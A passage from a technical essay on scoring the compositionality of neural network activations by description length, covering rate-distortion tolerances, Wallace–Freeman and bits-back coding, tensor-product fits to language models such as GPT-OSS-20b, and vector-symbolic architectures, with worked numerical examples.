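Here d measures the error, and y can be any object within the permitted error of x. If a lamp stands at 0.50213 metres and the permitted error is one centimetre, "1/2" is close enough.

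Someone still has to choose d and τ. Vereshchagin and Vitányi say that choosing d usually amounts to deciding which aspects of the data are relevant. For a sound recording, d might give little weight to frequencies that people cannot hear. The data can help somewhat in choosing τ. In one experiment, they describe a picture of a cross with artificial noise added. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best approximation differed from the original clean cross in only three pixels, and extra bits after that reduced the error much more slowly. This bend in the curve of error against bits marked the boundary between the cross and the noise. The synthetic table has a similar bend at τ = 0.01.

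Not every object has such a bend. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that these curves can take almost any shape the basic constraints allow. For some strings, doubling the permitted error from one-sixth of the bits to one-third hardly shortens the description. The curves are also uncomputable. De Rooij and Vitányi approximate them with standard compression techniques in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* and report good denoising, but their search for the best approximation is slow.

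Fixing the permitted error τ ensures that comparisons are made at equal error, and it removes noise from the count if τ is large enough. Stating τ as a fraction of the data's spread also removes the dependence on units. Fixing τ doesn't determine how precisely to store the codebook, beyond requiring the result's error to stay within τ.

### The best precision for a fitted number

The data limit how precisely any fitted number is worth stating, as they do for a codebook entry, whose best step shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The earlier coin came up A in 750 of 1,000 blocks, and stating that exact count took 10 bits. A grid with a spacing of 1/√1000, or about 0.032, has about 32 values, so stating a fraction on this grid takes 5 bits. The nearest grid value is at most 0.016 away from 0.75, and this error adds at most about one bit to the number of bits needed to encode the 1,000 choices.

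A number fitted to n samples should generally be encoded with about ½ log2 n bits. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry* attributes this result to Rissanen and explains it through the standard error, the typical error of an estimate. The standard error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and digits finer than the standard error are unreliable.

At n = 1,000 the rule gives about 5 bits, compared with 8.69 for each codebook entry in the standard example. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because ½ log2 n leaves out everything that doesn't grow with n. The computer scientist Chris Wallace and P. R. Freeman worked out a fuller formula, which Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator*, derive from an explicit code. For one number θ, the total length in bits is

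−log2 p(x|θ) − log2 π(θ) + ½ log2(n I(θ)) + ½ log2(e/12).

The first term is the length of the encoded data once θ is known. In the second term, π is the prior, the probability density for θ that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply one sample distinguishes θ from nearby values. For the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it is 1/σ².

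Each codebook entry in the standard example contributes to about 1,600 activations. With continuous noise, the last three terms add up to 12.94 bits on average, of which 5.32 come from ½ log2 n and 6.64 from the noise being 100 times smaller than the spread of the entries. If the noise were as large as the spread, the total would be only 6.30 bits.

The Fisher information also removes the dependence on units. Expressing an entry in centimetres instead of metres adds 6.64 bits to the second term and subtracts 6.64 bits from the third. Makalic and Schmidt note that the same cancellation holds for any smooth change of scale, including a nonlinear one.

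This applies the same rule to every codebook, so nobody has to choose a precision, but it doesn't help with the activations themselves. The remainder still depends on the data grid and is still full of noise.

The formula also assumes plenty of data for each number. A codebook entry has 1,600 activations to determine it, whereas the lamp's position in a single row has only 15. The derivation also requires the data to contain some information about every combination of parameters. Many neural networks violate this requirement, because doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* points out that, in practice, a two-part code for a network requires choosing a precision, and the choice affects the balance between model and data. Grünwald objects more generally that almost any fixed code for the model works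 with unlimited data, but there is no clear principle for designing one for small samples.

### Bits-back coding

Another approach sends numbers at very high precision, then subtracts the digits that carried no information from the message length. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace. The name "bits-back" comes from Hinton and van Camp, who applied the scheme to neural network weights in 1993 in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*.

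Suppose the data determine a number u only roughly, so that a range of values, described by a posterior distribution Q, would serve about equally well. The sender also has some unrelated random bits to transmit, and uses them to pick one precise value from Q. The sender transmits this value using the prior P, followed by the corrections that recover the data. The receiver now has the complete data and can work out Q by running the same procedure as the sender. The receiver can then recover the random bits from Q and the chosen value. Those bits are a second message, so they don't count towards the length of the first.

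With a rounding step δ, transmitting u takes −log2 P(u) − log2 δ bits, and the refund is −log2 Q(u) − log2 δ. The terms in δ cancel. The average net charge is

D(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(u) log2 [Q(u)/P(u)] du,

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior. It measures how much the data narrowed down the possible values of u.

Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the data determine u to within a standard deviation of 0.1. The average charges are as follows.

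| Rounding step | Bits sent | Bits refunded | Net charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.69 | 5.37 | 3.32 |
| 0.001 | 12.01 | 8.69 | 3.32 |
| 0.0001 | 15.33 | 12.01 | 3.32 |

The net description length equals the rate-distortion minimum for a permitted error of 0.1. In both cases, the description narrows u down by a factor of ten.

Hinton and van Camp object to storing all weights at one fixed precision, which they call "a terrible waste of bits". A network's predictions may hardly depend on some of its weights, so those weights can be very imprecise. In their method, each weight has its own posterior. A wider posterior reduces the bits needed to encode the weight but increases the bits needed to encode the network's errors, and training balances the two. Under the same approach, each codebook entry in the standard example takes 11.97 bits, whatever step the codebook uses.

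For 26 years this argument remained mostly theoretical for continuous numbers. Townsend, Bird and Barber (2019), in *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding*, built what they believe was the first working coder of this kind for continuous latent variables, the hidden numbers from which a model generates its data. They used a variational autoencoder, which converts each image into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from a sample. Each image's compressed bits supplied the random bits for the next image. On images of handwritten digits, the coder used 1.41 bits per pixel, close to the theoretical 1.39 for the same model. Precision beyond 16 bits per latent number made almost no difference.

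The first image has no earlier message to draw on, so the chain needed about 400 bits to start. This is negligible over 10,000 test images, but a single image would get no bits back. Bits-back code lengths therefore make sense for a table with many rows, but not for a single row.

*Bit-Swap* (Kingma, Abbeel and Ho, 2019) extended the method to models with several layers of latent variables. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) addressed the extra bits that result from an inexact posterior. The number of extra bits equals the divergence between the approximate posterior and the true one, and the paper's coders can make it as small as desired with enough computation. In a compositionality score, a poor approximation makes continuous parts appear to need more bits than they do.

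Bits-back coding treats all codebooks alike and removes the rounding step from the codebook and the parts, but not from the data. Honkela and Valpola point out that the precision of the data remains as an added constant, which still pulls the score towards 1.

A more basic objection is that bits-back coding needs a posterior with some width, and a deterministic network doesn't provide one. If the lamp's 30 activations are exact functions of position and brightness, they determine both quantities exactly. Bits-back coding then recovers no bits, and the code length again grows by one bit with each halving of δ. Honkela and Valpola note that a posterior concentrated on a single value turns bits-back coding into an ordinary two-part code.

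Treating a deterministic network's activations as if they contained noise means that somebody again has to choose a tolerance width, because the charge depends on how much noise is assumed. Suppose that each of the 15 position activations rises steadily by 1 along the rail. If the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the activations determine position to within about 2.6 millimetres, and the charge is 6.55 bits. Halving the assumed noise raises the charge to 7.55 bits.

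### A tolerance set by the network's behaviour

One can set that tolerance less arbitrarily by using the rest of the network. One can round a layer's activations, run the remaining layers on the rounded values and measure how much the output changes. The coarsest grid that leaves the output nearly unchanged sets the permitted error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues allow for this in their framework, where the tolerance can apply to either the reconstruction or the change in the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. For GPT-2, however, they assumed 7 bits per number instead of looking for the coarsest grid the model tolerates. Companies already run many language models with activations rounded to 8 bits or fewer, which suggests that later layers make little use of the remaining digits in a 16-bit or 32-bit format. But a format that works for a whole model doesn't show how coarsely a particular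 layer's activations could be rounded.

The tolerance can differ between activations, and an activation that later layers don't use needs no bits. Suppose that two activations each have a standard deviation of 1, and that an error e raises the loss by 100e² in the first and by e² in the second. If the loss may rise by at most 0.02 in total, equal errors can be as large as 0.014, and the pair takes 12.3 bits. Errors of 0.01 in the first and 0.1 in the second each add 0.01 to the loss, so they also meet the limit, but the pair then takes only 10 bits.

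Under this method, the score does not depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten lowered the standard example's score at a fixed δ, but it has no effect here because the rescaled network tolerates errors ten times as large.

Its weakness is that the result depends on more than the representation. Two people can get different tolerances by testing different inputs or accepting different changes in the output. Errors also build up when several layers are rounded at once, so a step that is safe for one layer may be too coarse when used for all of them together. And noise drops out of the count only if it doesn't affect the network's output. If later layers amplify a noisy activation, reproducing the network's behaviour means reproducing the noise.

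A layer might represent shape and colour separately even though the rest of the network uses only shape. Under this rule, colour takes no bits, so it adds nothing to the score. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure the parts a network uses, but not if it is meant to measure the parts its activations contain.

### A score with continuous parts

Elmoznino and colleagues left a continuous version of their definition for others to derive. The methods above suggest one. Replace each row's sentence with a list of parts u, which can be symbols, real numbers or a mixture. Let p be a distribution over such lists, and let f turn a list into a predicted row. For row n, let qₙ be the distribution over values of u that sender and receiver will accept for that row. The score is then

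C_τ(Z) = 1 + [K(p) + Σ D(qₙ‖p)] / [K(f) + R_τ],

where R_τ is the number of bits needed to bring the predictions within the permitted error τ. As before, p, f and the parts are the ones that make the total shortest. If the parts are all symbols and qₙ puts all its probability on one sentence, D(qₙ‖p) is −log2 p(wₙ), exactly as in the original definition.

A scheme based on shared random draws can justify the charge D(qₙ‖p). Sender and receiver share a long list of draws from p, and the sender gives the number of the first draw that is close enough. If a fraction 0.02 of draws are acceptable, that number is typically about 50, and stating it takes about log2 50, or 5.64 bits, plus a small overhead that the formula leaves out. The scheme needs no rounding step, and changing the units doesn't change the fraction of acceptable draws. Bits-back coding can't justify the charge directly, because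 the receiver now gets only an approximate row and can't reconstruct qₙ from it.

Suppose the lamp's table has 1,000 rows, and τ allows position and brightness each to be off by 1% of their range in either direction. Each part then takes 5.64 bits, for a total of 11,288 bits. If each of the 30 activations follows a curve with a 100-bit formula, f takes 3,000 bits and there is no remainder. The score is 1 + 11,288/3,000, or about 4.8, so a smooth representation with good parts no longer scores low merely because it is smooth.

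The choice of τ still affects the result, but in the opposite direction from δ. Halving τ raises the lamp's score from 4.8 to 5.4 because its parts can express finer distinctions. But in a noisy table, the score drops sharply once τ is smaller than the noise.

Noise can still be counted as parts. At τ = 0.005, the noise in the standard synthetic example takes 64,000 bits to encode. A program with 64 extra continuous parts per row could move those bits into the numerator. With 100 bits of additional code, the score would rise from 1.82 to about 190, while the total length would hardly change. This can't happen at τ = 0.02, because the noise takes no bits. The definition therefore passes the noise test only if someone has already set τ above the noise or limited the number of parts.

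The formula also doesn't require the parts to be separable. If the activations were entangled functions of position and brightness, also with 100-bit formulas, the score would still be 4.8. A layer with 15 activations that represented position alone would get the same score. Using the sum and difference of position and brightness as parts would leave D(qₙ‖p) unchanged, because the divergence doesn't depend on how the possibilities are labeled. As before, requiring f to be additive would usually determine which parts to use, but would be too restrictive.

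There is also no settled way to count the bits needed to describe f. A codebook of independent numbers can be encoded with the Wallace–Freeman rule or bits-back coding, but a formula or a trained network needs a prior over whole functions. The lamp's score depends on this choice, since 200-bit formulas would lower it from 4.8 to 2.9. The score also depends on the size of the table, and the same lamp scores about 39 with 10,000 rows instead of 1,000.

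The new terms may be easier to estimate than C(Z). *Minimizing Description Length in an Unsupervised Neural Network* (Hinton and Zemel, 1996) derives a description-length objective for training autoencoders, and Townsend and colleagues point out that the usual objective for variational autoencoders equals the expected length of a bits-back message. Training a variational autoencoder involves no abrupt switches between words. But its objective leaves out K(p) and K(f), as the discrete autoencoder's objective did.

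## Tensor-product representations

In Smolensky's tensor products, every activation can depend on every part of the structure, so nothing in a row of activations looks like a word. If the parts still come from a finite list, the scheme already meets the discreteness requirement, and the published definition applies to it without an added penalty for continuous parts.

### Binding and unbinding

Smolensky's scheme, set out in full in 1990, treats a structure as a set of fillers, each paired with a role. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Every filler and role has its own vector. The outer product f ⊗ r binds a filler vector f to a role vector r by multiplying each number in f by each number in r, which gives a matrix. The sum of these matrices encodes the whole structure.

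Suppose the filler vectors are A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 3), and the role vectors are (1, 1) for the first position and (1, −1) for the second.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ first | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| B ⊗ second | 0, 0 | 3, −3 |
| Sum for AB | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |
| Sum for BA | 2, −2 | 4, 2 |

Adding the filler vectors without roles would give (2, 4) for both AB and BA. The tensor product distinguishes AB from BA. With these roles, its left column holds the sum of the two fillers and its right column holds their difference.

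Multiplying the matrix by (½, ½) recovers the filler in first position, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the first role and 0 with the second. For AB this gives (2, 1), which is A. Multiplying by (½, −½) recovers the second filler, (0, 3), which is B. This unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. With fewer dimensions it is only approximate, but that doesn't affect the compositionality score, because the semantics only maps sentences to rows.

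Researchers who look for tensor products in trained networks usually allow one more step. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use the form

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here W is a matrix, not the list of sentences, and each fᵢ is a filler vector, not the semantics. W and b form an affine map, which can stretch, rotate and shift the space and change the number of activations. Without this map, a fit could fail just because a network stores the same numbers in a different order.

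### The sentence behind a tensor product

If the sets of fillers and roles are finite, the sentence for a row is its list of filler–role pairs. The semantics looks up the vectors, binds each pair and adds the results. The order of the pairs doesn't affect the sum, so a program that listed 16 pairs in random order would waste about 44 bits per row. The shortest program lists them in a fixed order. If every row has the same roles, it can list only the fillers.

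Concatenation is the special case of a tensor-product representation in which the roles are one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix for AB has A as its left column and B as its right column. Reading it column by column gives 2, 1, 0, 3, which is A followed by B. The synthetic tables in which Elmoznino and colleagues join word vectors end to end are therefore tensor products.

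At the other extreme, all positions share one role, so the sum records which words are present but not where. For 16 words from a vocabulary of ten, this reduces the information needed to specify a row from about 53 bits to about 19. With the noise of the standard synthetic example, such a table scores 1.15 instead of 1.41. The score falls because the representation expresses less, even though its semantics is about as simple.

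### The price of dense roles

The standard example has 64 activations, 16 positions and ten words. A tensor-product version can use fillers with four dimensions and 16 roles with 16 dimensions each, since 4 × 16 = 64. Suppose the role vectors are dense, meaning that all their entries are random numbers with the same spread as the codebook entries. The 40 filler numbers take 348 bits, as before, and the 256 role numbers take another 2,225. The sentences and the noise don't change, so the score is

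1 + 53,158/(348 + 2,225 + 129,515) = 1.40,

compared with 1.41 for concatenation.

If the program must also store a 64-by-64 map and 64 offsets, these 4,160 numbers add about 36,150 bits at 8.69 bits each, and the score falls to 1.32. Elmoznino and colleagues also count the bits for the matrices in their artificial grammars entry by entry.

These are fixed costs, whereas the sentences and the noise grow with the table. The following calculated scores show how the penalty shrinks.

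| Rows | Concatenation | Dense roles | Dense roles and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.400 | 1.343 | 1.103 |
| 1,000 | 1.409 | 1.402 | 1.316 |
| 10,000 | 1.410 | 1.410 | 1.398 |
| 100,000 | 1.410 | 1.410 | 1.409 |

The noise hides most of the difference. Without the noise, the score for 1,000 rows is 154 for concatenation, 21.7 for dense roles and 2.4 for dense roles with a map. All three use the same words and combine them equally regularly, and a later layer could undo the map with a single matrix.

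Dense roles can be described in few bits if they have a pattern. Suppose the 16 words are the leaves of a binary tree with four levels of branching, and the only stored roles are "left" and "right", with two numbers each. The tensor product of the four roles on the path from the root to a leaf gives that leaf its own 16-dimensional role. Four stored numbers, taking 35 bits, replace 256, and the score is again 1.41. A program could also generate random-looking roles from a short seed, as some vector-symbolic systems do.

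The program with both dense roles and a map is longer than necessary, because a general map can turn one-hot roles into any other independent set. The shortest program therefore drops the dense roles, which raises the score from 1.316 to 1.320. The figure of 8.69 bits per map entry assumes that the generator placed the entries exactly on the grid. For a map estimated from noisy activations, the Wallace–Freeman rule is more suitable, but it fails when the data can't separate one parameter from another, as with a map and dense roles. Using one-hot roles removes most of that problem. Each map entry then takes about 12.6 bits under this rule, and the score for 1,000 rows is about 1.29.

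A tensor product saves bits by using the same filler vector in every position. Without that sharing, the program would need a separate 64-dimensional vector for every pair of word and position. That comes to 160 vectors, or 10,240 numbers, compared with 4,200 for the map and fillers together. Even at 8.69 bits per number, storing the separate vectors would lower the score to about 1.24. A compression measure can therefore distinguish a word that recurs in several roles from a set of unrelated labels such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object", as long as the filler vectors are short compared with the number of fillers.

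### Blends of fillers

Tensor products allow a role to have a blend of fillers instead of exactly one. A blend of 70% A and 30% B has the vector (1.4, 1.6), which binds to a role like any other vector. McCoy and colleagues, who used only all-or-nothing fillers, point to systems with weighted blends as a way to combine discrete and continuous aspects of cognition. Smolensky, Goldrick and Mathis developed this idea in 2014 under the name Gradient Symbol Systems. In these systems, the weights vary continuously during processing, while a separate process called quantization pushes each role towards a single filler.

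A vocabulary of ten words has no word for a blend of two of them. If some position in the standard example held an even blend of two words, a sentence containing only one of them would typically be off by about 0.7 in each of four activations, about 70 times the noise. Correcting these errors would take about 25 extra bits in total.

Among the measures of description length for continuous parts, D(q‖p) suits a blending weight. It compares the range of acceptable values with the prior. The Wallace–Freeman rule doesn't suit one because it is for numbers that many rows share, and each weight belongs to one position in one row.

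Suppose the prior gives a 90% chance of a pure word and a 10% chance of a blend of two. Each of the ten pure words then takes 3.47 bits. A blend takes 14.5 bits: 3.32 to indicate that it is a blend, 5.49 to choose one of 45 pairs of words, and 5.64 to specify the weight to within 1% of its range in either direction. This is far fewer bits than naming one word and correcting the error would take. Once a state has settled on one word, encoding it takes only that word's ordinary code length.

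At a fixed tolerance, a discrete vocabulary can describe blends equally well. If it had fifty words for different weights, each word would take log2 50, or about 5.64, bits. The published definition permits such words, just as it permits digits for a lamp's position. Blends are therefore a problem for the discreteness requirement only if the vocabulary must consist of the fillers themselves.

Activations contain blends of words until the state settles, and then nearly pure words with small errors. The same system can therefore get different scores depending on when its activations are recorded.

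### Fitting tensor products to trained networks

In 2019, McCoy and others introduced a method for finding tensor products in trained networks and applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In 2020, Soulos and others extended the method to learn the roles automatically, applied it to a network that carried out simple commands, and changed the network's output by editing its vectors. Two papers from August 2026 apply the approach to large language models.

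The method, called DISCOVER, starts with a hypothesis about the fillers and roles in each input. It then trains filler vectors, role vectors and an affine map to approximate the network's own vectors. The researchers test the approximation by substituting it for the original vectors and counting how often the rest of the network still gives a completely correct answer.

McCoy and colleagues began with networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. They used four architectures, including two kinds of Transformer, and trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task. Roles that specified a letter's position from both ends of the list worked best. With these roles, the average accuracy with the imitation was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 combinations and above 99% in the others. A single shared role worked poorly. Roles based on the neighbouring letters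 also did worse, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 positional roles, so the positional roles didn't succeed because they had more adjustable parameters. A single shared role fitted reasonably well when the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, because their original order was then irrelevant.

McCoy and colleagues used tensor-product representations to imitate the vectors that seven language models produce at the full stop after a sentence or a list. They had trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from the original vector. When given the imitation instead, the decoder was always right for sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". For sentences with more varied grammar, roles based on linear position fitted much better than roles based on syntax.

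The most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of Python code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, the imitation's vectors replaced the model's own for the variable part of the input. The best roles were specific to the task and based on the assumption that the vector at each token (a word or piece of text) also encoded the tokens before it. With these roles, the model's average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

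The researchers also edited the model's vectors by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another. For example, when they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, the model usually responded as if the input had been worded that way. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Changing a filler mostly worked even when they edited only the token concerned, but changing a role often required edits at other tokens too, which suggests that information about structure is spread more widely.

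A good fit alone is weaker evidence for binding than it seems. If the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors have at least as many as there are roles, the map can send each filler–role pair to any vector. The fit then tests only whether the network's vector is a sum of separate contributions from the pairs, as in an additive decoder. The simple sentences met this condition, with 96 fillers, three roles and 100 dimensions for each kind of vector. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can assign unrelated vectors to the pairs in this way.

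They therefore withheld some pairs while fitting the imitation. For instance, the fitting data might exclude C in third position but include C elsewhere and other letters in third position. If the network had an unrelated vector for each pair, the imitation could match the leftover fillers to the leftover roles only by chance, and with three of each it would be right one time in six. It did clearly better than this in nearly every case, except for Transformers trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. These fits included a penalty that tends to remove whole groups of weights, which McCoy and colleagues found helpful. The results are good evidence that the networks reuse fillers across roles. They don't imply that a network would handle a combination missing from its own training, because the pairs were withheld only from the imitation.

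### What the fits leave in the remainder

A network can work perfectly with a noticeably inaccurate imitation of its activations, but C(Z) has to count every error. Zhang and McCoy (2026) report the size of these errors in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They fitted tensor products to recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-item sequences, and to models that processed sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student". They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in the activations that the imitation reproduces.

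If the errors are roughly normal and similar across activations, a fit saves about ½ log2[1/(1 − R²)] bits per activation compared with using one normal distribution for all activations. The last column gives the saving calculated from this formula.

| Networks | R² | Bits saved per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Six recurrent networks | 0.83–0.99 | 1.3–3.0 |
| Three sentence-embedding models | 0.90–0.94 | 1.7–2.0 |
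| Three language models | 0.64–0.74 | 0.75–0.98 |

GPT-OSS-20b had the best fit of the three language models, with an R² of 0.742. Its vector for a sentence has 2,880 activations, so the fit saves about 2,800 bits per sentence, or 67 million over the 23,717 training sentences. Describing the semantics takes far fewer bits. If the activations have a spread of 100 rounding steps, listing a separate vector for each of the 159 word–role pairs would take about 4 million bits. The fitted version, with 256-dimensional fillers, four-dimensional roles and a full map, would take about 26 million, so the list is the shorter program for a set of sentences this simple.

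The score is still almost exactly 1. There are 77 possible subjects, five verbs and 77 objects, so specifying a sentence takes 14.9 bits. The remainder takes about 22,200 bits per sentence, which gives a score of about 1.0007. Even an R² of 0.99 would raise it only to about 1.001. The score can therefore fail to distinguish a table that fits a symbolic scheme fairly well from one with no parts, because the scheme uses a few words to describe thousands of finely rounded numbers.

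The model computes the vector from the sentence, so the same sentence always gives the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. This remainder must therefore come from something the sum of pairs leaves out, such as how a particular verb changes its subject's contribution, and not from random noise. A richer semantics could capture some of it, but would make K(f) larger.

Giving each word–role pair a continuous strength captures much more. Zhang and McCoy used their fits to build sparse autoencoders with one feature per pair, where each feature's strength comes from the activations. For GPT-OSS-20b, R² rose to 0.985. At 8 bits each, 159 strengths would add at most 1,272 bits per sentence and save about 5,900 bits of corrections, so the shortest program would include them. If the strengths count as parts, the score rises to about 1.08. The improvement doesn't establish that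 the model uses graded symbols, because the sentences vary so little that any 159 well-chosen directions might reconstruct most of the table.

McCoy and colleagues found that removing the errors improved performance in one case. When their decoder reconstructed grammatically varied sentences from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it was right 71% of the time with the model's own vectors and 96% with the imitation. They conclude that the network implements a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the imitation is a cleaner version of it. They leave open whether the deviations are only noise or help the model with the less regular aspects of language. Either way, the deviations count against the representation in C(Z).

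A tolerance based on the network's behaviour would treat these errors differently. One of Zhang and McCoy's recurrent networks copied every test sequence correctly when the imitation replaced its 256 activations, although R² was only 0.985. Each sequence of six items from a vocabulary of 20 takes 25.9 bits. With 40,000 training sequences and the same assumption about rounding, exact reconstruction gives a score of about 1.02. If the permitted error is large enough to accept the imitation, there is no remainder to encode. The semantics, which has a separate vector for each item in each position, takes about 267,000 bits, and the score is about 4.9. But the copying task only tests whether the network retains the items and their order. Sentences that differ in three words are a similarly narrow test for a language model, and errors that are harmless there could matter when the model uses the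 same vector for something else.

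## Vector-symbolic architectures

Tensor products grow quickly when structures nest. Binding two 64-dimensional vectors gives 4,096 numbers, and binding the result to a third gives 262,144. Vector-symbolic architectures are a family of codes that keep every vector the same length, however deep the structure goes. Ross Gayler named the family in the 2003 paper *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* and noted that all its members reduce the D² products in the outer product of two D-dimensional vectors to D numbers.

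Parts that share the same D numbers interfere with one another, so a decoder can usually recover them only approximately. C(Z) depends on whether the parts generate the vector, regardless of whether they can be recovered from it.

### Binding without extra dimensions

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from the early 1990s, bind two vectors by circular convolution. Entry k of the result is

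(x ⊛ y)ₖ = Σᵢ x₍ₖ₋ᵢ₎ yᵢ,

where the positions wrap round from the last entry to the first. Binding (1, 2, 0) to (0, 1, 1) gives (2, 1, 3). All nine products in the outer product contribute, three to each entry.

Other codes multiply the two vectors entry by entry, which keeps only the D products on the diagonal of the outer product. Binary codes use exclusive or, which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. This is equivalent to multiplying entries of +1 and −1, with 0 standing for +1 and 1 for −1. Frady, Kleyko and colleagues (2021), in *Computing on Functions Using Randomized Vector Representations*, note that circular convolution also becomes entry-by-entry multiplication after a Fourier transform.

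Here is "cats chase dogs" in eight dimensions, with random-looking entries of +1 and −1.

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| cats | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| dogs | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| subject | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| object | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1 |
| cats × subject | 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| dogs × object | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Sum of the two pairs | 2, 0, 0, 0, −2, 2, −2, −2 |
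| Sum × subject | 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, −2, −2, 2 |

The last row shows the unbinding step. Multiplying by "subject" a second time cancels it, because each of its entries squares to 1, and leaves "cats" plus some interference. Clean-up then takes the dot product of this result with every noun in the codebook, which gives 10 for "cats" and 2 for "dogs". If the codebook also holds "birds", with entries (−1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1), it gives −2 for that. "Cats" is the best match, so its stored vector replaces the noisy one, and errors don't build up over later steps.

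Without the second pair in the sum, "cats" would have scored exactly 8. The extra 2 is crosstalk, or interference between summed items. Crosstalk was equally likely to be negative, and with enough items in the sum it can give a wrong word the highest score.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, calculated how often a wrong word outscores the correct one. For M items summed in D dimensions, the correct word's score is about √(D/M) standard deviations above a wrong word's typical score. When M is large, the same rule holds for holographic codes, ±1 codes and several others, whatever the distribution of their entries.

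### Crosstalk and the remainder

Crosstalk is a fixed function of the sentence, although it behaves like noise to a decoder looking for one word. Someone who has all the words and the codebook can compute the whole sum, including the crosstalk, so crosstalk adds nothing to K(Z|W,f). If the standard synthetic example used one of these codes for its 16 words and 64 activations, the remainder would still be the 129,515 bits of added noise.

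When the words are read back with M = 16 and D = 64, the correct word scores only two standard deviations above the others. By the 2018 formula, with a ten-word vocabulary, unbinding and clean-up would identify about two-thirds of the words correctly. If the generator instead concatenates the word vectors, C(Z) is nearly the same, but each word has its own four activations and a decoder rarely makes a mistake.

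Extra dimensions make reading easier, but they also bring extra noise for the program to reproduce. The following calculated figures leave out the codebook.

| Activations per row | Words read correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 67% | 1.41 |
| 128 | 88% | 1.21 |
| 256 | 98% | 1.10 |
| 512 | 99.97% | 1.05 |

So the version with the best score is the one whose parts are hardest to recover.

There is a good case for requiring a system to both store structure and retrieve it, as van Gelder's functional composition does. A system that stores who chased whom but can't retrieve it gets little use from the structure. Something similar can happen in trained networks. Zhang and McCoy found that linear probes, which read out a part with a single matrix, could not fully recover the items at some positions in two kinds of recurrent network. Yet outer-product approximations of the networks' vectors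 worked almost perfectly in place of the originals.

Kolmogorov complexity can't capture the second requirement, however, because it ignores running time. Given f, a short program can try all 10¹⁶ possible sentences and keep the one whose predicted vector is nearest. With real-valued codebook entries and noise of 0.01, that search would almost never pick the wrong sentence, so K(W|Z,f) is close to zero even where no practical decoder works. A useful test of whether a sentence can be read from its vector has to name a decoder, such as one unbinding step followed by clean-up, and its result depends on that decoder. It seems better to report the share of each sentence's bits that the decoder recovers separately from C(Z), since one can rise while the other falls.

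The accuracy needed in decoding also depends on the task. *VSA4VQA* (2024) describes a system that answers questions about photographs and stores the positions of objects in these codes. With 512 dimensions, the decoded positions had large errors, but the system answered about as many questions correctly as with 1,024 or 2,048.

Some codes round each sum back to +1 or −1. If the rounding follows a fixed rule, it is part of f and also adds no bits to the remainder. Breaking ties at random does add bits, and Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) round sums of zero this way in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*. With 16 words, about 20% of the entries tie, so a row of 64 activations contains about 12.6 random bits. Adding the 53.2 bits for the sentence gives 65.7 bits, more than the 64 needed to copy out the row. The shortest program would then copy out the rows without using the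 sentences, and a table with no other noise would score 1. If ties always became +1, the same table would score about 33, even with its codebook written out in full.

### Stored and seeded codebooks

In the standard example, the ten word vectors and 16 position vectors, each with 64 entries, contain 1,664 numbers in total. If these numbers have the usual spread of 100 rounding steps, listing them takes about 14,460 bits, compared with 348 bits for the 40 numbers in the concatenated version.

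Some options take fewer bits. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, mark a word's position by rotating the entries of its vector, one place for each step along the sentence, so they need no position vectors. Entries restricted to +1 and −1 take one bit each. Most engineered systems produce their vectors from a seed with a pseudo-random generator, so a program can include the generator and seed instead of the vectors. The last row below assumes that the generator and seed take 200 bits.

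| Codebook | Bits | Score | Score without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 vectors, normally distributed entries | 14,460 | 1.37 | 4.7 |
| 10 word vectors, positions by rotation | 5,560 | 1.39 | 10.6 |
| 26 vectors, entries of ±1 | 1,664 | 1.41 | 33 |
| Seed and generator | 200 | 1.41 | 267 |

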